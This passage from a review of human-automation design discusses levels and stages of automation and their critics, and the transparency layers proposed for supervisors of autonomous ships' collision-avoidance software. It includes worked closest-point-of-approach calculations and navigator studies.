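A more basic objection comes from Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich, who argue that designers should begin by examining how the person and the machine depend on each other, rather than by dividing up the work. Their method, co-active design, analyses this interdependence to decide what the machine should do. *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods* (Kaber, 2019), a review of a 2018 debate in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, covers this method among others.

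On a ship, a designer who divides functions might assign detection to the software and emergency intervention to the supervisor. Johnson and colleagues would have the designer ask how the two depend on each other. The software may need the supervisor to confirm that a faint echo is a small boat. The supervisor needs to know that the software's identification is uncertain and how soon it needs an answer. A table that lists detection as "automated" does not show this exchange, although the boat's safety may depend on it.

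The objection is strong against treating the division of work as a finished design, but weaker against using the stages to describe the work. An analysis of interdependence still needs a list of activities to examine, and sensing, analysis, choice and action would be a reasonable start.

Others object that people do not think in four steps in order. They loop back, for example when a navigator's suspicion about an echo guides the next look at the radar, and they also skip steps. In the 2018 debate, Cummings proposed building on a 1983 model by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, which distinguishes behaviour based on skill, on rules and on knowledge. In rule-based behaviour, people recognise a familiar situation and respond in a way they already know. An experienced officer may see a routine crossing and turn to starboard without comparing alternatives, so there may be no separate decision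 stage to automate or support.

A person and a machine may also work on different problems at the same time. Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg, in *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, propose a design in which one might work on goals while the other works on plans, and the automation consults the human when it can no longer cope alone. A supervisor might be considering whether the ship should enter a crowded strait while the software plans the ship's next turn, and a single four-step sequence would not describe both.

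Parasuraman and colleagues conceded much of this in 2000 and defended the model as a useful simplification. Jamieson and Skraaning question whether it is useful. Experts had classified six nuclear scenarios by level of automation for a study in 1998. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to check the classifications by counting the automatic devices involved and measuring how long each was active. They could get almost any classification, depending on the formula they chose.

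Engineers in other industries have also had trouble using levels of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a report for the FAA that found several airlines had given up rigid levels because pilots can combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in many ways. At a 2014 workshop on oil drilling, a software architect asked whether anyone had found levels useful, and nobody said yes. Both examples are mainly evidence against a single scale of levels. A separate level for each stage would better describe a cockpit where pilots combine features, but Jamieson and Skraaning argue that the more finely researchers divide the scale, the closer they come to describing each system individually, without being able to predict anything about the next one.

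### What the defenders answered

David Kaber, an industrial engineer who had helped develop levels of automation, opened the 2018 debate by discussing many of the criticisms of them. EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* lists some of these, including that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome. Kaber still wanted to keep the levels and describe them in more detail, with the expected effects of each on performance, workload and awareness. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he argued that levels are convenient and that designers should not discard them before they have something better. The two critics replied that a convenient model that predicts poorly could mislead designers of dangerous plants, and that the lack of a replacement does not make a model correct. They are right about prediction, but designers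 can also use the stages as a checklist, which does not require the stages to predict anything.

Wickens (2017) defends the model's predictions in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, and argues that researchers can address some of Kaber's concerns by simplifying the trade-off model in some respects and elaborating it in others. In Kaber's summary, the elaborations would have to account for sudden changes in how people respond as automation increases. The proposed boundary between informing and deciding is one such change. This research programme is reasonable, but it needs experiments with professionals, which are still scarce.

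Endsley took a position between the two camps. Her model of how people oversee autonomous systems, in *From Here to Autonomy*, keeps levels of automation as one design choice among several, alongside features of the display. Kaber later suggested that designers use levels to compare broad concepts, then co-active design to work out the details and test prototypes with users. That would answer Johnson and colleagues only in part, because designers would already have divided the work by the time they examined interdependence.

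### From dividing work to designing displays

None of this research directly tests a display organised by stages. The experiments in the meta-analysis varied how much of a task the machine did. Onnasch and colleagues checked whether the type of display explained why some studies showed a stronger trade-off than others, and found no sign that it did. Because they had so few studies, they did not rule out that good displays help.

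There are other reasons to show the supervisor more about the software. According to the NASA presentation, transparency can reduce the problems that come with a higher degree of automation. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) uses aviation cases to argue that the main job of human factors is to specify how the interface shows what the automation is doing, including when it works as designed but the result is unsafe. However, a designer could organise this information by vessel, urgency or the supervisor's next task just as well as by stage.

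If automation that decides does affect people differently from automation that only informs, the supervisor of an autonomous ship may most need help understanding why the software chose a manoeuvre, because they miss the understanding that comes from choosing it themselves. A display could show the planned turn and the reasons for it. But the generation effect comes from producing an answer, and reading one may not have the same benefit. To test whether the display should be organised by stage, researchers would have to give supervisors the same information grouped by stage and grouped in some other way, and compare how quickly they notice the software's mistakes.

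## How were the stages fitted to a ship's collision-avoidance task?

In their 2022 review of transparency research, Van de Merwe and colleagues proposed the four stages as a basis for a supervisor's display. Their example was a ship's anti-collision tool, although none of the 17 experiments they reviewed involved ships. A display could show the result of each of the tool's steps, from the objects it detected to the manoeuvre that scored best on fuel, time and safety.

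Van de Merwe and colleagues drew on earlier research on compatibility, which suggested that people accept a machine's proposals more often, and respond to them faster, when the machine processes information much as they do. That research does not show that people would benefit in the same way from a display that presents a machine's reasoning in human steps when the machine works quite differently. The researchers called the model a starting point and wrote that its suitability for setting transparency requirements needed further study.

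The model also provides only four headings for a display's content, so somebody still has to find out what a supervisor needs to know under each.

### What a navigator needs and what a supervisor needs

To fit the stages to collision avoidance, van de Merwe's group used goal-directed task analysis, in which analysts identify a person's goals, then the decisions each goal requires, then the information each decision requires. For example, an officer who wants to pass a crossing vessel safely must decide, among other things, which ship should give way. To decide that, the officer needs to know where the other vessel lies relative to the bow, what kind of vessel it is, whether it can manoeuvre freely, and whether the two ships can see each other.

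Starting with goals is useful when the equipment is about to change. If analysts had listed only an officer's actions, such as looking out of the window or adjusting the radar, much of the list would no longer apply once the officer moved ashore. The goal of deciding which ship gives way would still apply, whether a person or a machine made the decision.

Amit Sharma had already used the method for conventional ships, interviewing seven experienced navigators about the information they need for situation awareness. Van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, extended it to supervised collision avoidance. The analysis drew on a study of the COLREGs and on bridge observations and interviews involving a total of 11 navigators. In *Teaming with automation in future maritime systems*, a 2023 talk to a Norwegian human-factors forum, van de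 Merwe also listed written procedures, traffic situations and case studies as sources, and said the results were checked in workshops with experts.

The analysis needed both the rules and the observations, because the two do not always match. According to *Safe Vessel Operations*, a paper on navigators' tacit knowledge, the legal interpretation of the COLREGs may differ greatly from how navigators conventionally avoid collisions, because the rules leave so much to judgement. The rules also cover rarer situations that an analyst might never see by watching navigators.

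The navigators could describe their own work from experience, but few people had ever supervised an autonomous ship, so the list of what a supervisor needs is partly extrapolated from conventional navigation. Eleven navigators are probably enough to identify the main items, but they could not report which ones they had missed during a long, quiet watch ashore.

A navigator mainly needs facts about the traffic and the ship. A supervisor needs many of the same facts, and also needs to know how the software has interpreted them. For example, a navigator wants to know that a crossing vessel is a little under six miles away, while a supervisor also wants to know whether the software has the same distance and whether the sensors that supplied it are working properly. Navigators already know their own intentions and preferred margin, but a supervisor has to learn from a display what the software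 plans to do and what minimum CPA it tries to keep.

This difference affected how van de Merwe and colleagues checked their sample displays in 2023. They showed five traffic situations to two navigators, who talked aloud as they studied the screen. The researchers wanted to hear how the navigators thought the system would resolve each encounter, rather than how they would resolve it themselves.

Supervisors still need their own view of the traffic. *Study of the risks and regulatory issues of specific cases of MASS* (Øie, Norstein and Johnsrud, 2020) examined a concept in which one bridge operator ashore supervises three identical uncrewed ships between Gothenburg and Frederikshavn. One major concern was that the software might fail to detect an object and so raise no alarm, and that the operator, whose attention is divided between three ships, might miss it too.

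Showing the software's detections would help only partly. If the software misses a small wooden boat, its list of detected objects will omit the boat but still look complete unless the supervisor can compare it with something else. Øie and colleagues pointed out that a remote operator relies largely on the same data as the software. The operator can therefore help with detection only if the data come in a form that a person can interpret and the software cannot. The supervisor thus also needs information that is not about the software's reasoning, such as a camera image, which might show the boat.

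The task analysis produced a list of information that should be available but did not determine how much of it to display or when. Van de Merwe and colleagues expected that showing everything at once would overload the supervisor, and that showing a few isolated items would not explain enough. They therefore returned to the four stages to divide the list.

### The maritime stages and the DNV guideline

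The stages already had maritime names in a 2018 guideline for autonomous and remotely operated ships from DNV, then called DNV GL. It divides the control of a function into condition detection, condition analysis, action planning and action control. The 2021 edition, *Autonomous and remotely operated ships*, describes how a designer can get approval for new technology of this kind.

In a report for the European Maritime Safety Agency, DNV GL summarised how the 2018 guideline defines the four parts. Detection means acquiring the information needed to control the function, from sensors or people. Analysis means interpreting that information to understand the situation. Planning means working out what has to change, such as the ship's course or speed, and action means making the change. According to the guideline, this division is particularly suitable for navigation.

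DNV wanted designers to state whether a person, the system or both would do each of the four parts, much as Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had intended. It added the safety condition that, for each part, people and machine together should be at least as capable as the conventional arrangement. For example, a ship without a lookout on board should be no worse at detecting a wooden boat than a ship with one.

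Other classification societies have adopted similar divisions. France's Bureau Veritas kept the original names from 2000, while Japan's ClassNK uses three steps: situation awareness, decision-making and action. ABS's *Requirements for Autonomous and Remote Control Functions* (2022) uses monitoring, analysis, decision and action. This gives the stages a practical advantage that does not depend on psychology, because a shipbuilder seeking approval may have to describe the system in roughly these terms anyway and could use the same description to plan the supervisor's display.

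In a 2023 talk, Van de Merwe compared the two uses of the model. It can help designers decide which parts of a system to automate, or which information from the system to disclose to the supervisor. On an autonomous ship, software handles every stage, so only the choice of what to disclose remains.

Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023), in *Towards an approach to define transparency requirements for maritime collision avoidance*, applied this idea to the results of the task analysis. They adapted the stages to collision avoidance to sort the information into "unique and distinct layers". Each stage uses the output of the one before it. The ship concept that Øie and colleagues based on the DNV guideline gives a good idea of what happens between the stages.

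Condition detection starts with signals from the radar, AIS, cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Microphones pick up other ships' sound signals, and other sensors measure wind, current and waves. The system records these readings, checks them against one another and outputs a set of detected objects. In the crossing encounter, this would be one vessel to the north-east, with its position, course and speed.

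In condition analysis, the system works out what these objects mean for the ship. In Øie and colleagues' concept, the software first identifies each object's type, and alerts the operator if it cannot do so with enough confidence. It then predicts where the object will go and checks for conflicts with the ship's own plan. It bases the prediction on the object's course and speed, a database of how different kinds of vessel manoeuvre, and the COLREGs. Van de Merwe calls the output a risk picture. For the crossing vessel, it would include a CPA of half a mile in just under 22 minutes.

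Action planning uses the risk picture to compare possible manoeuvres and choose one. Its output is a set of planned actions, such as turning 40 degrees to starboard and returning to the original course once the other vessel is clear. Action control converts the plan into commands to the rudder and engines, and its output is the executed action, such as the turn. Øie and colleagues treated planning and control as a single phase, but van de Merwe kept them separate, as in the 2000 model.

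### Sorting the information

In *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, van de Merwe and colleagues put the sorted information into sample displays. The table lists the items they chose and illustrates each stage with an example from the crossing encounter.

| Stage | Information disclosed to the supervisor | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Condition detection | All the vessels the system has identified; a first classification of each by ship type and conflict type; the status of the sensors | A motor vessel just under six miles to the north-east; radar and AIS both working |
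| Condition analysis | Which vessels matter most, and which is on a collision course; the type of encounter; where the ship has room to manoeuvre; further data on the other vessels; the factors behind the choice of safe speed | Vessel crossing from starboard; CPA half a mile, below the minimum; free water to starboard |
| Action planning | The planned track for the next 18 minutes; whether the ship intends to give way; its current and next actions, including speed | Give way by turning 40 degrees to starboard |
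| Action control | No separate items; the current action appears with the plan | Ship now turning to starboard |

The last row is nearly empty because van de Merwe and colleagues considered the final stage to involve only execution, not information processing. That is reasonable if the purpose is to explain a decision, since the reasons for a turn all come earlier. It is less satisfactory for a supervisor who has to check that the turn is happening. A strong current, a damaged rudder or a heavy load could make the ship turn more slowly than planned. The supervisor could work this out by comparing the ship's track with the plan, but would notice it sooner if action control included an explicit warning that the ship was falling behind the plan.

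Several items in the other rows could easily go under a different stage. For example, Van de Merwe and colleagues put a first classification of a vessel under detection, while Øie and colleagues had made it the first step of analysis. The boundary between the two stages is hard to draw. The difference is unlikely to come from a misunderstanding of the guideline, because both groups were working with DNV's scheme, and Øystein Engelhardtsen of DNV checked the 2020 report and co-authored the 2023 paper.

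The definitions favour placing a vessel's type under analysis, because deciding that an echo is a fishing boat means interpreting it. The type of conflict, which the 2023 displays also include under detection, is even more clearly an interpretation. A vessel's type could still belong under detection when it comes directly from the vessel's AIS broadcast, since the software then only has to read it. A type inferred from a camera image may be wrong in a different way. The supervisor would benefit from knowing which source the software used, but the label "motor vessel" doesn't show that under either heading.

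DNV GL's definitions for the European agency put prediction under analysis, as the 2000 model did. But another vessel's predicted track may depend on what the ship itself is about to do. The crossing vessel might eventually turn to avoid the northbound ship if that ship holds its course, but will probably carry on as before if it turns early. So a predicted track that assumes the other vessel will respond to a certain manoeuvre is partly a product of the ship's own plan.

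A sample display of a head-on encounter shows this overlap more clearly. It highlights the vessel on a collision course and another vessel that the system treated as important during the avoidance manoeuvre. Both appear as results of analysis. But the second vessel matters because of the turn, so the system must have worked out a possible turn before it could identify that vessel. It therefore cannot have gone through the stages just once, from analysis to planning. When DNV GL adopted the stages, it warned that they depend on one another and may have to repeat.

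Giving way is another item with two sides, a duty and an intention. The type of encounter determines which ship must give way, so the duty belongs to analysis. The 2023 displays put "GW" with the plan, where it means that the ship intends to give way. One label is usually enough because the duty and the intention match. However, a stand-on ship may have to manoeuvre if the other vessel fails to act. The supervisor then needs to see both that the ship is supposed to stand on and that it is about to turn, because otherwise the turn might look like a misreading of the rules.

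Safe speed is perhaps the hardest case. The COLREGs require every vessel to keep to a safe speed at all times, and list factors to take into account, including visibility, traffic density and how quickly the ship can stop. Sensors can measure some of these directly. Van de Merwe and colleagues placed the factors the system had considered under analysis, and the speed of the current and next actions under planning. This division is sensible, but it leaves out how the system weighs the factors to choose a speed. Given the same fog, traffic and stopping distance, one system might slow to eight knots and another to five because its designers wanted a wider margin. A supervisor who sees only the factors and the resulting speed could not tell how much weight the system gave the fog.

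A designer could settle most of these cases by putting each item at the stage where the system produces it and repeating it at any later stage where it affects the result. The crossing vessel's type would then appear once as a classification and again, if relevant, among the reasons for giving way. The layers would still be distinct but no longer "unique", which is a small loss on a working display because supervisors mainly need to know where to look.

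Consistent sorting matters more in research. Suppose an experiment finds that people perform better when they can see the results of analysis. If one team counts vessel types as analysis and another counts them as detection, they could explain the same improvement differently. Jamieson and Skraaning had run into a similar problem when they tried to check classifications by level of automation.

### What if the software does not work in stages?

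So far the argument has assumed that the software produces detected objects, then a risk picture, then a plan. Some collision-avoidance programs are not built like this. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, used a planner that one of them, Tor Johansen, had earlier developed with colleagues and that is well known in maritime work. It generates a range of possible tracks for the ship, each with a different change of course or speed, and predicts how the other vessels will move. It then gives every track a total cost:

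total cost of a track = cost 1 + cost 2 + … + cost 7

The seven costs include the risk of collision, compliance with the COLREGs, departure from the autopilot's course and speed, and change from the previous course and speed. The planner selects the track with the lowest total cost, the ship follows it for five seconds, and then the planner runs again.

In this arrangement the risk calculation is part of the search for a manoeuvre, so the risk picture is not complete before planning starts. The planner calculates a CPA along each possible track, and in the crossing encounter each option gives a different one. The CPA is half a mile if the northbound ship holds its course and speed, about 0.9 miles if it turns 25 degrees to starboard, 1.7 if it turns 40 degrees, and 1.4 if it keeps its course and slows from 12 knots to six. These figures assume that the ship changes course or speed instantly.

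The planner also applies the COLREGs differently from a navigator. A navigator might reason that the other vessel is to starboard, so their own ship must give way and should turn to starboard. The planner adds a cost for poor compliance to the six other costs. It may well choose the same turn, but it could also choose a manoeuvre with a somewhat higher compliance cost if that reduced the risk of collision enough. A display that showed "crossing, therefore give way, therefore turn to starboard" would describe reasoning the planner had not followed.

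This matters when the supervisor uses the display to predict what the ship will do next. A supervisor who believes that the software follows a fixed rule will expect a turn to starboard in every such crossing. If slowing down has a slightly lower total cost in one of them, the ship will slow down instead, and the supervisor may conclude that something has failed. An explanation in familiar terms can therefore make the software harder to predict if those terms do not match the calculation.

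Jose and colleagues still found the adapted stages useful. They treated choosing a track from the available alternatives as action planning, and tried to explain that stage in particular. This works because the planner compares alternatives, and its separate costs record how each one scored. The other stages were less prominent in their simulations, which assumed that the software knew the exact positions of the other vessels. On a real ship, the planner would depend on a detection system, and any detection errors would affect every track it considered.

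Neural networks raise a more serious difficulty, but how serious depends on what the network does. A ship might use one only to recognise objects in camera images and leave the rest to a conventional program. People may then be unable to follow how the network recognised a boat, but its output, "boat, bearing 045 degrees", is still a separate piece of data that the planner uses. A display can show that output accurately without explaining how the network produced it.

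A single network that turns sensor data directly into a rudder command need not produce a list of objects or a risk picture. Engineers could run a separate program alongside it that detects vessels and draws them on the screen, but the screen could then show the wooden boat clearly while the network steering the ship took no account of it. For a supervisor, this is probably worse than having no detection layer, because the display would give false assurance that the network had taken the boat into account. The planned track could also be misleading. If the network calculates only the next rudder command, a line showing the next 18 minutes is a forecast of its behaviour, not a plan it has made.

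None of this rules out a display based on stages. Van de Merwe and colleagues intended the stages to match how people process information, and never required the software to be organised that way. A supervisor will still want to know what is nearby, what it means, what the ship will do and whether it is doing so, and designers have to decide where the display gets those answers.

The safest answers are data that the software produced and used in making its choice, such as the list of vessels passed to the planner or the planner's score for each track. A display can also include values calculated separately, such as the closest point of approach (CPA) if no vessel changes course. This CPA is true and useful even if the planner never used it, and it becomes misleading only if the display presents it as the reason for the turn. Designers could avoid this by labelling such values as information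 about the situation and keeping them apart from the system's reasons.

Engineers can also test whether an item affected a decision in the way the display shows. They could replay an encounter in a simulator, remove the wooden boat from the sensor data and see whether the planned manoeuvre changes. One unchanged manoeuvre would prove little, because another vessel might have required the same turn. But if removing small boats never changed the manoeuvre across many encounters, a display that listed them among the reasons for it would be wrong, even if it sorted the information clearly by stage.

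## What does each transparency layer show, and which comes first?

Van de Merwe and colleagues sorted the supervisor's information by processing stage, then drew three sample displays over the same radar picture. The first shows only what the system has decided to do. The second adds the analysis behind the decision, and the third adds the data behind the analysis. Each addition is a transparency layer, a set of displayed information that reveals one stage of the system's processing.

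### The three layers on screen

The supervised ship is at the centre of the radar picture, and another vessel is approaching it head-on. Navigators can have the radar draw a line from each vessel, called a vector, to show how far that vessel will travel in a set time. The sample displays use six minutes.

The decision layer shows the ship's planned track for the next 18 minutes, in three steps of one vector each. It also shows the give-way label "GW" and, to the left, a table of the ship's current and next actions, including its speed. A supervisor can see from these that the ship is about to turn 12 degrees to starboard.

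The table is most useful when the ship plans to slow down without turning. Each six-minute step is 1.2 nautical miles long at 12 knots and 0.6 at six knots, so the planned track gets shorter but does not bend. A supervisor who looked only at the picture could easily miss the change.

The analysis layer ranks the other vessels by colour. Red marks the oncoming vessel, because its predicted CPA is smaller than the minimum the system tries to keep. Orange marks a second vessel that the system considered important during the turn. Short labels give the encounter and vessel types, such as "HO" for head-on and "MV" for motor vessel. An indicator around the ship shows where it can manoeuvre within one vector length. Two more tables give details of the other vessels and the factors the system considered in choosing a safe speed.

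The acquisition layer puts a green circle around every vessel the system has detected, adds a first classification of each, and reports the status of the sensors. In the second display, an unmarked echo could be a vessel that the system had detected and judged unimportant, or one it had not detected. The circles remove this ambiguity because an echo without one is something the system has not recognised as a vessel.

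### Why the plan comes first

The four-stage model runs from sensing to action, but the transparency layers start with the decision and work back towards the sensors. The model does not rank the stages by importance, so van de Merwe and colleagues considered what a supervisor would want to know at a minimum. They suggested that it was whether the system can avoid the collision at all. The decision layer comes closest to showing this. A supervisor who wants to know why the system chose its plan can then look at the analysis, and after that at the input data. Their companion paper on transparency requirements also sets the system's decisions and planned action as the minimum.

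This order suits a supervisor who has to accept a manoeuvre or take over. The supervisor can accept or reject a planned track, but not a list of 20 detected vessels. If the track runs towards shallow water, the supervisor can step in without first finding out what went wrong.

The main argument for holding the other layers back is that showing everything at once burdens the operator. In a 2023 talk, van de Merwe listed the risk of information getting "lost in the noise" among the limits of transparency. A later experiment with these layers suggests that the burden may be extra time. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (2024), van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues found that navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions when the display also showed its reasoning, although their workload did not increase.

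Van de Merwe and colleagues gave no separate layer to the stage of carrying out the manoeuvre, because they saw it as execution only. The slides from the 2023 talk, however, list execution of the action among the outputs to disclose.

### A head-on encounter in numbers

The sample display comes without distances or speeds, so the following figures are an illustration. The supervised ship is heading north at 12 knots. Another motor vessel is six miles ahead and 0.2 miles to port (left), heading south at 12 knots. With east and north as the two coordinates, its relative position and velocity are:

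**r** = (−0.2, 6)

**v** = (0, −12) − (0, 12) = (0, −24)

The formulas for TCPA and CPA then give:

TCPA = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|² = 144 / 576 = 0.25 hours, or 15 minutes

CPA = |(−0.2, 6) + 0.25 × (0, −24)| = |(−0.2, 0)| = 0.2 miles

Now suppose the ship immediately turns 12 degrees to starboard and keeps its speed. Its own velocity becomes 12 × (sin 12°, cos 12°), or about (2.49, 11.74), so:

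**v** ≈ (0, −12) − (2.49, 11.74) = (−2.49, −23.74)

TCPA ≈ 141.9 / 569.7 ≈ 0.249 hours, or just under 15 minutes

CPA ≈ |(−0.82, 0.09)| ≈ 0.83 miles

If the system's minimum CPA is 0.8 miles, the original course falls well short of it, and 12 degrees is the smallest whole number of degrees that meets it. The layers would then show the following:

| Layer | What it would add to the screen |
|---|---|
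| Decision | A planned track bending 12 degrees to starboard, in three steps of 1.2 miles; "GW"; current action: course 000, 12 knots; next action: course 012, 12 knots |
| Analysis | The oncoming vessel in red, labelled "HO" and "MV"; its CPA of 0.2 miles and TCPA of 15 minutes; room to manoeuvre to starboard; the factors behind keeping 12 knots, such as good visibility and light traffic |
| Acquisition | A green circle around the oncoming vessel and every other vessel detected, including distant ones that do not affect the plan; a first classification of each; radar and AIS both working |

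The planned track shows how long the ship will stay on its new course, which the instruction "turn 12 degrees to starboard" does not. The CPA is 0.83 miles only if the ship holds that course until the other vessel has passed. If it turned back to the north after two steps, the CPA would drop to about 0.70 miles, below the minimum. The supervisor could see this early turn as a bend in the track at the start of the third step.

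The calculation also assumes that the other vessel does nothing, although it should turn to starboard too. If it made the same 12-degree turn at the same time, the CPA would be about 1.44 miles. A supervisor should not read "GW" to mean that the other vessel may hold its course.

A navigator might reject this plan using the decision layer alone, without knowing anything about the system's sensors or how it ranked the traffic. The COLREGs call for a change of course large enough for another vessel to notice readily, by eye or on radar, but do not specify how many degrees. Løvoll, Karolius and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Collision Avoidance Robustness to Establish Situational Awareness Requirements*, used a threshold of 10 degrees, which they called "somewhat arbitrary". A 12-degree turn barely exceeds that threshold. A 30-degree turn would be much more obvious to the other vessel and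 would raise the CPA to about 1.75 miles.

Checking the execution is harder. After six minutes on course 012, the ship should be a quarter of a mile to the right of its old line. If it had settled on 006 by mistake, it would be only an eighth of a mile to the right and would eventually pass the other vessel at about half a mile. The gap between these two positions is about 2 per cent of the radius of a six-mile radar picture. The supervisor would probably notice the wrong heading sooner if the table showed the ship's actual heading next to the ordered one.

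### What navigators made of the displays

Two navigators, one with five years of experience and the other with 19, reviewed the sample displays. Besides the head-on encounter, they looked at a crossing in which the ship was the stand-on vessel and another that it resolved by changing only its speed. They also looked at a situation in which a vessel that could not manoeuvre freely was overtaking the ship, and one in which the ship was overtaking a slower one on its way into a harbour. The team used the navigators' corrections and suggestions in the final version. According to Van de Merwe's thesis, five navigators were involved over the whole development of the interface.

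A review like this can catch a confusing label or a missing item, and the range of situations was sensible. But two people describing finished displays could not show whether starting with the decision works better than starting with the detected vessels. Van de Merwe and colleagues also left weather and technical failures out of their test situations, so the navigators had little reason to use the acquisition layer to check whether the system had missed something.

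Another Norwegian experiment shows how people manage with little more than a decision layer. Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset (2023), in *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships*, put seven final-year deck-officer students in a full-scale bridge simulator. The students were told to imagine that they were responsible for eight ships from a remote centre and would be called when a ship's software needed a person to verify its planned action. On reaching the simulated bridge, they had at least 60 seconds before the ship needed to manoeuvre. The software's only explanation was a proposed route on the electronic chart, though the students could also use the radar and look out of the windows. An experienced navigator had in fact drawn the eight routes beforehand and deliberately made four of them worse than they could have been, though none would have caused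 a collision.

The students rated the ease of understanding how the system had arrived at its suggestions at an average of 59 on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. In interviews, they said they could often work out the reason from the traffic and the COLREGs, but five of them found this much harder when the system was dealing with more than one ship. One of the four officers who tried the contrastive explanations of Jose and colleagues said the trajectory was enough in the first encounter, which involved a single vessel. Starting with the decision seems to work for a simple encounter, although the evidence comes from very few people.

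When two ships approached from starboard, the students misread the decision itself. They thought the proposed route would take their ship to port and ahead of both vessels, but it passed behind the first and then turned to port to leave more room for the second. A line on a chart shows where a ship will go but not when, and in this case the timing determined whether the ship would pass ahead or behind.

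The six-minute steps in van de Merwe's decision layer would have partly helped with this, but to see which ship passes ahead, a supervisor also needs to know where the other ships will be at the end of each step. All seven students asked for a trial function that would fast-forward the encounter. A designer could meet the same need by adding the other ships' predicted positions to the decision layer, even though predicting them belongs to analysis. The minimum display would be slightly larger than the one van de Merwe and colleagues proposed, but the plan would be much harder to misread.

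The students' other requests correspond fairly closely to the later layers. Three wanted the system to mark the vessels it had taken into account, as the red and orange markings do. Four wanted to know which COLREG rules it had applied and why it had assessed the manoeuvre as correct. The students rated their understanding of how the system built up its picture of the traffic at only 40 per cent, and all seven wanted information about this. The proposed route clearly left them with questions about what the system had detected, although their requests do not show that having this information would improve their decisions.

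The students rated the system's accuracy at 60 per cent on average, even though half of its routes were poor. Each rating comes from a single question, and a route can be safe without being the best one. Still, a plausible route did not reliably make the students suspicious.

### The fishing boat that the system missed

The case for starting with the decision is weakest when the plan looks good but the data behind it are incomplete. Suppose that in the head-on illustration there is also a small wooden fishing boat without AIS. It is 2.35 miles ahead of the ship and 1.5 miles to starboard, heading west at five knots. If the ship kept going north, the boat would pass astern, just under half a mile away. If the ship turns 12 degrees to starboard, the boat's relative velocity becomes:

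**v** ≈ (−5, 0) − (2.49, 11.74) = (−7.49, −11.74)

After 0.2 hours (12 minutes), the boat's relative position is (1.5, 2.35) + 0.2 × **v**, which is almost exactly zero. The turn that avoids the oncoming vessel would therefore cause a collision with the boat.

If the system has not detected the boat, the decision layer looks the same as before, with a turn in the right direction and the label "GW". Even if the radar shows the boat's echo, the echo is a mile from where the boat and the ship will meet, so the planned track appears clear.

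The analysis layer makes the plan look even better. It correctly identifies the oncoming vessel as the main risk, and its indicator shows room to manoeuvre to starboard. The indicator covers only the next six minutes of travel, so at first it doesn't reach the boat. But as the ship got closer, it would still show the water around the boat as free. A supervisor who followed the reasoning carefully would find no mistake, because the system reasoned correctly about the vessels it had detected.

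Of the three layers, only acquisition can expose the omission, and only if the radar picked up the boat and the display keeps the original radar picture underneath the circles. If the software then filtered out the echo as noise, the supervisor may see an echo without a green circle.

The choice of background therefore matters a great deal. Madsen and colleagues chose an electronic chart partly because it lacks the clutter and noise that can appear on a radar screen. This makes a proposed route easier to read, but a chart that shows only AIS targets would omit the fishing boat. The students in their study could still compare the chart with a radar. The four officers in the study by Jose and colleagues had a map and a table of target vessels, but no radar plotting aid or live camera picture. Jose and colleagues suggested that this might partly explain why the officers were unsure whether they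 had enough information to accept or reject a manoeuvre.

If no sensor detects the boat, the acquisition layer cannot show it. Every echo has a circle, and the status table may correctly list the radar as working, because a working radar can still miss a small wooden hull. Marking a sensor as faulty would be a useful warning but would not show what the sensor had missed.

Løvoll and colleagues measured how errors in sensing another vessel's position affect the ship's manoeuvres. They ran simulated encounters 1,000 times at each of several levels of random error. In a head-on encounter, the average passing distance fell from 374 metres without error to about 365 metres at the higher levels. In a crossing, it fell from 358 to about 330 metres. These reductions are modest, the simulator was simple, and the experiment did not test vessels that the sensors missed completely.

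The ship also made more course changes of over 10 degrees as the errors increased. A supervisor might notice such noisy data in the decision layer, because the planned track would keep changing. An undetected boat gives no such warning, since the planner can still produce a steady track around the vessels the system has detected.

It can also reveal a missed vessel if that vessel was the only reason to manoeuvre. If the system had missed the oncoming ship, with nothing else nearby, the planned track would have continued straight ahead without the label "GW". A supervisor who saw the large echo ahead would quickly realise that something was wrong. Missing the fishing boat is more dangerous because the oncoming ship provides a convincing reason for the turn. This kind of miss is more likely in busy waters, where one manoeuvre may have to keep clear of several vessels.

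### Weighing the gap against the burden

Extra information does burden a supervisor, but in this encounter there would be some time to read it. If the ship waited for approval, each minute of delay before the 12-degree turn would reduce the CPA by about 0.04 miles, or some 80 metres, and a larger turn could make up for that. Spending a few seconds looking for echoes without circles would do almost no harm compared with hitting the fishing boat.

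The burden is much greater for someone responsible for eight ships, as the students were told they were. A supervisor who studied every layer for every ship would have little time left for the one that needed help. Van de Merwe and colleagues are probably right that the supervisor should see the plan first, but the screen should show more than the plan when the supervisor decides whether to trust it.

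Navigators' preferences also support putting the plan first. *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2025) found that nautical students and licensed navigators preferred layers that helped them project what would happen next. But it also reported a tendency towards passive decision-making. In the fishing boat example, an operator who passively accepted the sensible-looking plan would end up in the collision.

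One solution would be to move the green circles from the acquisition layer to the minimum display and leave the classifications and sensor tables where they are. The three sample displays never show the decision with only the detections, because they always add the analysis first. Yet the circles take up little space, and a supervisor can compare them with the radar echoes without reading any text. In open water, they would add only a few marks to the screen.

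In a harbour approach with dozens of vessels, the circles could become clutter. A designer might draw them only around detected vessels within about two miles of the planned track, and shade that area so that the supervisor knows where to expect them. The fishing boat starts about a mile from the track, so its circle would be missing from an area where the supervisor expects one. Faster boats would require a wider area, since a vessel travelling at 20 knots can cover six miles in the 18 minutes that the track shows.

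## Why build on processing stages and not on situation awareness?

When van de Merwe's group chose the four processing stages for its ship display, the most widely tested model for organising such information was Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT). Of the 17 transparency experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed in 2022, eight used SAT, one used a model by the psychologist Joseph Lyons, and eight drew on a mixture of sources. None relied on the four stages alone, so the case for the stages rests more on argument than on testing.

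### The SAT model

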